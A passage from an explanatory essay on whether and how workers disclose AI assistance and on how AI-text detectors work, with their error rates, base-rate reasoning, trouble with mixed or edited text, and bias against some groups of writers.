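Ye argues that a trace also can't determine who should answer for a judgement, and proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution picks the judgements that matter most and, for each one, requires a person who can explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. The checkpoints don't require a record of every prompt. The consulting firm might set them for the main recommendation and any figure that affects safety. The manager could ask the analyst why she rejected the other eight suggestions, and what happens to the plan if a driver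 falls ill. Good answers would show that she understands the idea, but not that she thought of it.

### The incentive to keep quiet

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16 per cent, investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI in their advertisements by 18 per cent, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20 per cent. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, and when participants were familiar with AI.

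Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure always lowers the manager's trust in the analyst by 1 point, and exposure lowers it by 2. If she conceals her AI use, her average loss is 2 points multiplied by the chance of exposure, so she loses less by concealing it whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. If exposure lowered trust by 4 points, the threshold would be 25 per cent. In an office where nobody looks at chat logs, the chance is probably much lower than either. Making exposure more damaging would also hurt anyone the manager wrongly accuses.

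People seem to want disclosure but also punish it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed 547 people a message from someone called JT and told them who had written it. Participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.4 out of 7, and on average did not expect a disclosure to make them view a text more negatively. Yet they rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.6 for a social media post he wrote alone and 4.8 for one he wrote with AI help. For a work email, the ratings were 5.5 and 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for offices, but participants read only one short email, about remote work. The rating also fell to 4.1 when AI wrote the email.

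Other evidence suggests that the penalty is not universal. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits to open-source projects and found that those explicitly crediting AI met only slightly more scrutiny and no backlash. But the developers chose whether to credit AI, and those who expected hostility may have decided not to. Most mentioned AI in some way, but very few credited it with writing code.

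### When a statement helps

Schilke and Reimann's result may depend on what readers assume when nobody tells them whether AI was used. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) told about half of 69 machine learning experts whether each research abstract was human-written, model-written or model-edited. The other experts had to guess, and they were right 35 times out of 98, when chance would give about 33. The guessers looked for stylistic clues, and one mistook a human author's complicated phrasing for a model's. The experts who had been told paid more attention to evidence and clarity.

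On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in the human-written abstracts was 0.38 among the guessers and 0.78 among those who knew. For edited abstracts, it was 0.28 and 0.83, and for fully generated abstracts, 0.51 and 0.54. So the statement seems to have raised trust mainly in abstracts that contained the authors' own work.

But the guessers knew that AI might be involved, because the researchers had asked them to look for it. A manager who reads a report without thinking about AI has no suspicions to resolve, so disclosure may only give them unwelcome news. As more readers come to suspect AI everywhere, those who are told nothing will become more like the guessers, and disclosure may do less harm to the people who make it.

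### When people think disclosure is necessary

The analyst and her manager may disagree about whether she needs to disclose her use of AI. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to imagine either reading or writing a text made with AI help and say whether disclosure was necessary. Participants considered disclosure more necessary when the writer could not have produced comparable work without AI, or when the writer used its output nearly word for word. The writer's effort made no significant difference.

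Readers wanted disclosure more than writers did, but the published estimates imply that the gap depended on whether the writer or the AI led the work. When the writer let the AI lead, writers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were about 80 per cent lower than readers'. For example, if 75 per cent of readers wanted disclosure in such a case, only about 38 per cent of writers would. The gap almost vanished when the writer had steered the AI closely. Writers are therefore least inclined to disclose when readers most want them to.

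Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate the need to disclose AI use from 1 to 5 (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, 2026). Generating synthetic data scored 4.0, proposing hypotheses 3.5, writing or editing code 3.0 and finding relevant literature 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when the human did little and checked loosely, and fell by nearly as much when the human led and checked closely. By these standards, the analyst should mention both the depot idea, which resembles a hypothesis, and the table, which she hardly supervised.

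Mohapatra and Pruthi also analysed 13,867 real statements from two conferences. Nearly all the ICLR 2026 statements mentioned editing, which survey respondents thought rarely needed disclosure. This could be because authors use AI for editing more than for anything else. It is more worrying that 71 per cent of respondents expected authors to accept responsibility for the content, but only 23 per cent of the ICLR statements and 2 per cent of those at the other conference did so. The same statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. It included all the expected details but can hardly have been accurate for all 95 teams.

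Colleagues may need a simpler disclosure. One worker quoted in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) didn't mind AI use as long as people were clear about "what & how much you validated". Unlike a bare admission of AI use, such a statement shows the recipient where to look for errors.

### Reducing the cost of honesty

A firm could make everyone complete the same disclosure form, including people who used no AI, so that disclosure doesn't single out the honest. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI and 30 of them say so. Of the 70 who say nothing, 30 used AI, so a manager who knows these numbers has reason to suspect all 70, which is unfair to the other 40. Compulsory statements remove that suspicion if people tell the truth, but the firm can't easily check that they do, and the 95 identical statements show how quickly a requirement can produce boilerplate. Compulsory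 statements also don't remove the penalty for using AI, which is why Adidas engineers stopped using it when the company made attribution mandatory. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing translation help can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, and they suggest hiding statements about language help while reviewers judge a paper.

Alternatively, employees could keep records and show them only on request. This protects privacy in ordinary cases and preserves evidence for disputes, including misconduct hearings. It also suits many readers. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred one line wanted more detail on demand. However, managers may ask only the people they already suspect. The firm could reduce this risk by requesting records for a random one in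 twenty reports and for every report that affects safety. It would also have to accept drafts or an explanation from people who have no chat log. Ye warns that workers who expect managers to read records as proof of laziness will turn to private tools, so this approach depends on how managers use the records.

A third arrangement hides the statement until the manager has scored the report's quality. The statement then cannot lower that score, as AI labels did for identical text in the writing experiments. But the manager may still guess whether AI was used, which seems to distract readers from quality. Hiding the statement also only postpones the penalty to the person's own ratings, and it withholds information needed to check the work. A manager who doesn't know that an AI system produced the temperature table and that nobody checked it has no particular reason to look at it.

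The arrangements work better together. Everyone at the firm could complete a short form, which a colleague could use to check the facts while the manager scores quality without seeing it. The manager would then read the form and judge the analyst's contribution separately, asking for records only under the rule above. This takes a second person's time, which may be worth it for a report whose errors could spoil a shipment but not for a routine email. The case for combining them is inferred from separate experiments, which tested statements rather than whole procedures.

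### A statement for the depot report

Kent State University's *GAI Use Disclosure* page points authors to a list from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of what to disclose: the content affected, the action taken, the tool, its purpose and the human oversight. If the analyst also accepts responsibility and notes what records exist, the statement might read as follows.

> I used an AI assistant for two substantial parts of this report, and elsewhere only to improve my wording. I asked it for ways to reduce night mileage, and shared night deliveries was one of its nine suggestions. I rejected the other eight and spent two days testing this one against the drivers' hours. I can explain the calculation and why I rejected the others. The assistant also drafted the table of storage temperatures, and I changed its layout. I have not checked the figures against the manufacturers' data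 sheets, and they should not be used until I have. I have kept the conversation and my spreadsheet, and can show them to my manager with the client's details removed. I am responsible for the whole report, including the parts the assistant drafted.

The statement would also name the assistant and its version. It would give no percentages, because no single figure could describe both the depot idea and the table. The manager could use the paragraph on deliveries to decide how much credit she deserves, and could check it by asking her to explain the calculation.

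The sentence about unchecked figures matters most because it could have saved the shipment, but it is also the one she has most reason to leave out. Writing it might well have prompted her to check the table instead.

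## Reading a detector's score

Suppose the analyst had written no statement and kept no records, and her manager ran the report through a detector that returned "60% AI". The conclusions the manager could draw would depend on how the software calculated that score and on how many of the firm's reports AI writes.

### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually choosing one of the likelier ones. The simplest detectors run a finished text through a language model and record how probable each word was, given the words before it. They usually summarize these probabilities as perplexity, which is 1 divided by their geometric mean. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. If the last word's probability were 0.01,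 perplexity would be 6.3. Detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that AI wrote the text. Some also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability of the words varies across a text. GPTZero relies on both, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Predictable prose is a real signal of AI use, but people write it too. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) mentions technical fields with standard formulations and people writing in a second language as examples.

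A second family of detectors compares probabilities instead of relying on their absolute level, which also depends on the topic. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies. Gehring and Paaßen (2025) explain in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* that a model's output tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so small changes usually make it less probable. Human text sits near such a peak less often. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the altered copies with a comparison between each word and the alternatives the model could have produced at that point. Binoculars uses two models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so dividing them partly cancels its effect.

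The third family consists of classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or AI. Some use features that a researcher picked, such as vocabulary or sentence length. Others learn their own distinctions from the raw text. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, writes that the raw-text classifiers are usually slightly more accurate, but their decisions are hard to explain and they can perform much worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The developer of Pangram, a commercial detector in this family, reports repeatedly retraining it on difficult human texts to push false positives towards zero.

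Detectors need retraining as new AI models come out. Hao trained detectors on essays from several OpenAI models. Detectors trained on essays from the older models generally did poorly on essays by GPT-5, while one trained on essays from all the models worked very well on each. An accuracy figure therefore applies to the AI models in the test and may be too high for a newer one.

### From a score to a verdict

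Each of these methods produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scores thousands of human-written abstracts and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, so about 1 per cent of similar human-written abstracts will be wrongly counted as AI-generated.

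A score means very little without that step. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates for several detectors at the same four thresholds. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 47.3 per cent of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7 per cent at 0.95. Binoculars flagged at most 0.07 per cent at any of the four thresholds. A score of 0.6 could therefore be strong evidence of AI writing on one detector and common for human writing on another.

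A score of "60% AI" may be a share of the text rather than a probability, and it does not mean a 60 per cent chance that the analyst cheated. Turnitin sells a detector to schools and universities. Its page *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the percentage as the share of the qualifying text that the software attributes to a language model, and describes the score as one data point for a teacher to weigh. Even a score that is a probability concerns where the words came from, and whether the analyst did anything wrong depends on the firm's rules. If the firm allows AI assistants, a correct score of 100 per cent would not show that she broke a rule.

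### How accurate current detectors are

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four AI models write a matching passage for each, and ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. To compare detectors that score on different scales, they set a limit on false positives, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it, and measured how much AI text it missed. The ranges below cover the four AI models.

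| Detector | AI text missed, false positives limited to 0.5% | AI text missed, false positives limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's 100 per cent miss rate comes from how its scores are distributed, rather than from a collapse in detection. It wrongly flagged 0.71 per cent of human passages, about 14 of them, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. Because those 14 had scores close to the maximum, the only way to bring the rate of wrongly flagged human passages below 0.5 per cent was to flag nothing.

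Jabarian and Imas also tried a false positive limit of 0.01 per cent, but their sample is too small to test it, since one false positive among 1,992 passages is already 0.05 per cent. They set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look slightly more accurate than it is.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors at their default settings. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When newer AI models wrote from a short, plain request, Pangram missed none of 297 passages, GPTZero missed 2 and Originality.ai missed 1. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 30,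 32 and 53 passages, or 10 to 18 per cent. They missed 24 to 29 per cent of the imitations of scientific writing.

Finding no false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. This follows from the rule of thumb that no errors in n independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 divided by n. That limit may be too low, because each author supplied five passages, so the passages aren't fully independent. Published writers are also a poor stand-in for an analyst writing about depots, so these rates may not carry over to her.

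Some error is unavoidable however good the software becomes. For every possible text, Schnell compares the probability that a human writer would produce it with the probability that an AI would. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities over all texts gives the overlap, which is 0 if no text could come from both sources and 1 if both produce every text with the same probability. If both sources are equally common, the best possible detector has an average error rate of half the overlap, so with an overlap of 10 per cent, no detector can do better than 5 per cent. An AI system that imitates a person's style presumably increases the overlap, which fits Epoch's results.

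### The probability that a flag is right

The manager has a flagged report and wants to know whether AI wrote it. The false positive rate doesn't answer this, because it starts from reports that people wrote, and the manager starts from a flag. Going in the other direction requires the base rate, the share of all the reports being checked that really are AI-generated. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

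probability that a flag is right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all texts that are AI-generated and flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged at all. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags 90 of the AI essays and 9 of the 900 human ones. A flag is then right 90 times out of 99, or 91 per cent of the time. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same detector flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human ones. A flag is then right only 65 per cent of the time, so about one in three flagged students is innocent.

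| Share of essays that AI wrote | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 65% | 27% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Each cell gives the probability that a flag is right, assuming a detection rate of 90 per cent. Epoch's result can't rule out a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. At that rate, and with a base rate of 2 per cent, a flag has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

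Base rates are hard to find and vary a lot. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that in spring 2023 Turnitin's detector found more than 80 per cent AI writing in 3.5 per cent of 38.5 million submissions. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, ran Pangram on two groups of its own submissions, and 42.7 per cent of position papers scored 90 per cent or more, compared with 9.3 per cent of papers about datasets and evaluations.

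The share of texts flagged differs from the base rate because it includes wrong flags and leaves out misses. Subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing the result by the detection rate minus the false positive rate, gives an estimate of the base rate. If the detector above flags 28 of 1,000 essays, the estimate is (2.8 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2 per cent. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that could vary by language, length and type of site. They estimated that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

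The consulting firm could run this calculation on a year of reports without accusing anyone, but it would need error rates measured on reports like its own. The best source is probably its archive from before 2022, where every flag is a false positive.

### Human readers as detectors

Most suspicion starts with a person who thinks a text sounds like AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested the accuracy of such hunches on 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Five people who regularly used language models for writing or editing judged every article. Their majority verdict was wrong only once, when they judged an AI article to be human, and they did as well as the best commercial detector in the test.

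Four other readers, who never used language models or didn't use them for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles and about 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to chance. They were still confident, at 4.0 on a 5-point scale compared with 4.4 for the frequent users. Many took a neutral tone or an unusual word as a sign of AI.

By this formula, such a hunch is weak evidence. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 reports, readers like these would suspect 57 of them and about 465 of the 900 written by people. A suspected report would then have an 11 per cent chance of being AI-generated, barely more than the 10 per cent chance before anyone read it. Individual frequent users caught, on average, 93 per cent of the AI articles in that first batch and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones. If one of them suspected a report, the chance would be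 roughly three in four.

The readers' majority vote was much more accurate than some of the individual readers. Across all 300 articles, one of the five caught only 59 per cent of the AI texts, and another wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the human ones. Paying five readers cost about $10 an article, which is affordable for a disputed report. But the test covered only AI models from 2024 and published journalism. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, machine learning experts did little better than chance at guessing the origin of research abstracts.

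### Mixed text

All these error rates come from texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI system. Most joint work mixes the two, and detectors are least reliable on mixed text.

Detector scores are less reliable on short texts. A score built from word probabilities is an average, and averages over few words are noisy. In Jabarian and Imas's test, false positive rates on passages of under 50 words reached 2.5 per cent for Pangram and 3.3 per cent for GPTZero, both for restaurant reviews. GPTZero also missed up to a fifth of the AI-written passages of that length, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Turnitin gives no score for texts of under 300 words, according to *Canvas*, UW-Superior's guide to the software.

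*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) summarises a study of 1,445 texts that people wrote with an AI system. In almost half of them, the average passage by a single author, human or AI, was three sentences or less. The best method for working out who wrote which part reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that gives one result for every 300 words cannot show who wrote each part when the author changes every 60 words.

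Editing causes a different difficulty, because the correct label is unclear. If the assistant drafts a sentence and the analyst rewrites half of it, neither "human" nor "AI" is correct. The reverse case, human writing that AI has polished, matters most for false accusations, since many rules allow it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took peer reviews from before 2018 and had language models improve their grammar and flow without changing the content. Pangram had flagged none of the original reviews, and GPTZero had flagged 1 per cent. After polishing, Pangram labelled 3.1 per cent as "AI" rather than "Mixed", and GPTZero 3.4 per cent.

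Earlier results were far worse. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43 per cent of human texts after one model had made extremely minor edits to them, and GPTZero flagged 65 per cent. The NeurIPS chairs had a recent model proofread, copy-edit or translate ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none. Commercial detectors have probably become more tolerant of light editing, but the three tests used different texts and editing models, and ten passages are too few to rule out a rate of 3 per cent.

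Wrongly flagging 3 per cent of polished essays is enough to matter. In the earlier example, AI wrote 20 of the 1,000 essays. If half of the other 980 students used AI only for polishing, as the rules allow, the detector would wrongly flag about 15 of their essays and correctly flag 18 of the AI-written ones, even if it never flagged unaided writing. A flag would then be right about 55 per cent of the time.

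Raising the threshold to protect polished essays means missing more of the fully AI-written ones. Gehring and Paaßen put essays on a scale of eight levels, from unaided writing to essays that AI wrote from the task description and then disguised. They allowed the detectors to wrongly flag 5 per cent of acceptable essays. When only unaided writing was acceptable, their best detector caught 91 per cent of the unacceptable essays. When student essays that AI had corrected or rewritten were also acceptable, it caught 39 per cent.

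A "Mixed" label is less reliable than an "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely mislabeled them "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower-confidence verdicts. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "Mixed" labels included.

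### What a percentage means for mixed text

Pangram divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words, gives each a probability of containing AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged. If the analyst's report has ten windows and Pangram flags six, the score is 60 per cent. But a flagged window may contain human sentences, and an unflagged one may contain AI sentences, so AI could have written much more or much less than 60 per cent of the words. NeurIPS warns that even a score of 100 per cent doesn't mean that AI wrote the whole text.

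The percentage also depends on the size of the windows. When the chairs reduced them to about 100 words, the share of the same position papers scoring 90 per cent or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. They also tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, which scored an average of 100 per cent with the default windows, 91 per cent with 100-word windows and 62 per cent with 50-word windows. A score of about 60 per cent could therefore come from a mixture of human and AI writing or from a paper written entirely by AI.

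Turnitin's percentage covers only long-form prose, according to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view*, and the software marks scores between 1 and 20 per cent with an asterisk because false positives are more common there. The temperature table in the analyst's report, which the assistant drafted and nobody checked, isn't prose, so it wouldn't count. The idea of sharing night deliveries also came from the assistant, but the analyst may have explained it in her own words, so the score may miss it. The paragraphs she wrote herself and asked the assistant to polish could raise the score. The manager would then have a high score that reflected the analyst's own work and not the error.

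### Why agreement between detectors proves less than it seems

A manager who checks a flagged report with a second detector learns less from a second flag if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 1,000 reports, and each detector flags 90 per cent of AI reports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If their errors are independent, both detectors flag about 16 of the AI reports but only 1 in 10,000 human reports, so a double flag is right 99 per cent of the time. If the second detector instead flags half of the human reports that the first one wrongly flags, both flag about 5 of the 980 human reports. With the same 16 AI reports flagged twice, a double flag is then right about 77 per cent of the time.

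Detectors make the same mistakes when they react to the same features. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people writing English as a second language. The average false positive rate was 61 per cent. If the detectors' errors had been independent, at most about 3 essays would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were. Those 18 had unusually low perplexity, so the seven verdicts on them were largely a single piece of evidence.

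A second detector is probably a better check on the first if it is of a different kind. Visokay and colleagues combined Binoculars, which compares probabilities, with an open version of Pangram, a trained classifier. They left out Pangram's commercial version because its errors were too closely tied to those of the open version to count as a separate reading. Two detectors from the same company may therefore add little to each other. A manager rarely knows how a commercial product works inside, so it may be hard to tell whether two detectors differ in kind.

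The same caution applies to several flagged passages in one report. If Pangram wrongly flags 3 per cent of polished windows, and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least five out of ten is about 5 in a million. Saha and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if something in an author's own style sets off the detector, because it would do so repeatedly. Their reviews were too short to test this. One could check this by running the detector on reports the analyst wrote before she had an AI assistant. If it flags those too, the flagged windows in the new report are weak evidence, however many there are.

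## Comparing detector error rates across groups of writers

Running a detector on the analyst's old reports shows how it classifies one person's writing. A firm that checks everyone's reports, or a school that checks every essay, also needs to know whether the detector wrongly flags some groups of honest writers more often than others. The best-known claim that detectors do this concerns people who write English as a second language. It comes from the 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays.

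### Learners of English

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14. All but two of the TOEFL essays set off at least one detector. The average false positive rate for the eighth-graders' essays was 5 per cent.

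Liang and colleagues think this happens because learners know fewer words and tend to choose common ones, which gives their essays the low perplexity that many detectors look for. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell to 12 per cent. When they had it simplify the wording of the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 per cent.

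These rewrites are better evidence than the original gap, because each essay's author and topic stayed the same. They also make the detectors look worse, because the detectors were much less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after an AI system had revised them.

The experiment had weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledged. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The TOEFL candidates and the eighth-graders differed in age and essay topic as well as language. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence of bias. It noted that Turnitin had reported finding no bias in tests on larger collections of longer texts, although the 2023 experiment hadn't included Turnitin's detector. Bias would still be unsurprising, according to the paper, because second-language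 writers probably keep closer to standard sentence patterns.

### Larger tests

Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL, built detectors using 10,000 essays by real test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT. All the essays answered questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. The detectors were almost 100 per cent accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers, although perplexity was among the features they used. Hao, also at ETS, considers the 2023 sample small and argues that a carefully developed detector need not be biased.

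These were favourable conditions, though. Hao explains that exam candidates answer known questions in a fixed time under supervision, and that thousands of authentic answers are available for building and testing a detector. A school that buys a detector to check homework on any topic has none of these advantages.

Whether learners write more predictably than native speakers also depends on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the essays from the 2023 experiment with a newer language model and again found the TOEFL essays more predictable, with an average perplexity of roughly 12, compared with 20 for the American ones. In Czech the order was reversed, with averages of roughly 32 for learners and 24 for native schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but misspellings and wrong word endings make it less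 so, and Czech has many endings. The researchers tried three kinds of detector on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against learners.

*Who Writes What* avoids the problem of different topics by using essays that 2,569 students wrote on the same two subjects. Most of the students were Asian learners of English, and only 73 were native speakers. Their proficiency, and whether English was their first, second or a foreign language, affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors, while gender and field of study affected only some. However, accuracy falls both when a detector wrongly flags a student's essay and when it misses an AI essay written to imitate such a student, so a difference in accuracy doesn't show which students would be falsely accused more often.

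Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, 2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them English learners. They counted a difference between groups as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for at least 5 per cent of what their statistical model explained about a detector's errors.

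| Pupils compared | Detectors with a meaningful difference | Whom they flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Learners of English and others | 4 of 16 | Learners, in all four |
| Poorer and better-off | 5 of 16 | Better-off pupils in three, poorer pupils in two |
| White and non-White | 2 of 16 | One in each direction |
| Girls and boys | 1 of 16 | Girls |

Only the result for learners has a consistent direction, and it comes mostly from inaccurate detectors. A separate test measured how often each detector scored an AI essay above a human one, where chance would give 50 per cent. Three of the four did so 26, 48 and 67 per cent of the time, and the fourth 81 per cent. The best of the 16, an open detector called Desklib, did so 99 per cent of the time, and its average scores for learners and other pupils were almost identical. Across all 16, the more accurate detectors tended to be less biased, although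 the correlation was moderate (−0.49).

The method probably understates the bias. The statistical model held perplexity and length constant, so it compared how detectors treat learners and native speakers whose essays were equally predictable and equally long. If detectors flag learners because their essays are predictable, that comparison leaves out much of the harm to accused learners.

Stowe and colleagues also looked at combinations of characteristics. Seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag non-White learners than other pupils, and only one was significantly more likely to flag White learners. This difference may reflect sample size rather than racial bias, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners. Chance errors are nearly three times as large in the smaller group, so a bias of the same size could be significant for non-White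 learners and undetectable for White learners. When the researchers separated the racial groups, most detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander pupils more often and Black pupils less often.

These 16 do not include any of the leading commercial products, and the comparisons for those come mainly from the companies that make them. Pangram says that its detector wrongly flags 0.032 per cent of learners' texts, compared with 0.01 per cent of texts in general. It also repeats Turnitin's own figures for texts of at least 300 words, 1.4 per cent for learners and 1.3 per cent for native speakers. If these figures are right, the gap that Liang and colleagues found has almost disappeared in these products. But the companies choose which texts to test and have an interest in the result.

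### Formal prose by native speakers

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found that detectors wrongly flag polished, formal prose by native speakers most often, and non-native and dialect writing less often. One detector, a classifier built on the language model ELECTRA, flagged 70 per cent of formal student essays and 34 per cent of New York Times articles at its default setting. It gave the median formal essay a 99.5 per cent probability of being AI-generated, compared with 10.5 per cent for the median text that an AI system wrote at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often.

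Smirnov attributes this to typicality, or how predictable a text seems within the detector's internal representation of language. Recent AI systems write more typical prose than professionals do. When Smirnov compared texts of the same length, 74 to 98 per cent of the AI texts were more predictable than the median professional's. A detector that relies on typicality will therefore classify the most polished human writing as AI-generated.

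In an experiment that supports this, correcting the grammar of non-native writers' essays without changing the content raised their estimated probability of being AI-written by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as it did for writing that was already fluent. Learners' mistakes may therefore protect them from being wrongly flagged, and they may lose that protection as their English improves. The Czech essays fit this, because proficient learners' essays were more predictable than ordinary learners'. *The impact of falsely detecting AI-generated text on academic assessment* (Waked, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in handwritten exams from a university writing course, which were run through several detectors. Exams with higher grades were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

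Smirnov goes further and argues that this unfairness can't be removed from a detector that also has to recognise text from AI models it has never seen, because typicality is the only signal that carries over to them. To catch 90 per cent of the text from unfamiliar models, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69 per cent of formal human writing from other sources. None of the 56 detectors in the study was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising text from unfamiliar models.

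This argument is probably too pessimistic about the best products. In the test by Epoch AI, a third of the human passages were scientific, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them while catching nearly all the plainly prompted AI text. These companies can retrain their detectors on new AI models, so they may not need to rely on typicality alone. Smirnov also found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare probabilities, didn't rate formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. The argument applies best to detectors trained once and never updated, which may describe many of the free ones.

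### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparisons between groups of writers leave some doubt because the groups may differ in topic, age or purpose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem in *Style as a Confound* by comparing 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with the same manuscripts after a professional editor corrected them. They ran 13 open detectors on both versions. The table covers five of these detectors and only manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as free of modern AI writing.

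| Detector | How it works | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word probabilities | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Compares probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Compares probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The highest and lowest rates in this table reflect the choice of threshold as well as the detectors. The researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all 13 detectors, which suits some much better than others. They also tested no AI text, so the experiment can't show whether Binoculars is accurate or simply flags very little at that threshold.

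The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT rate manuscripts as more likely to be AI-written and MAGE rate them as less likely, and heavier editing generally produced larger changes. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. The paper's tables give different figures for how much editing changed the two detectors' false positive rates, but they are consistent on the direction of change for each detector. One of the paper's authors works for Wordvice, the company that edited the manuscripts.

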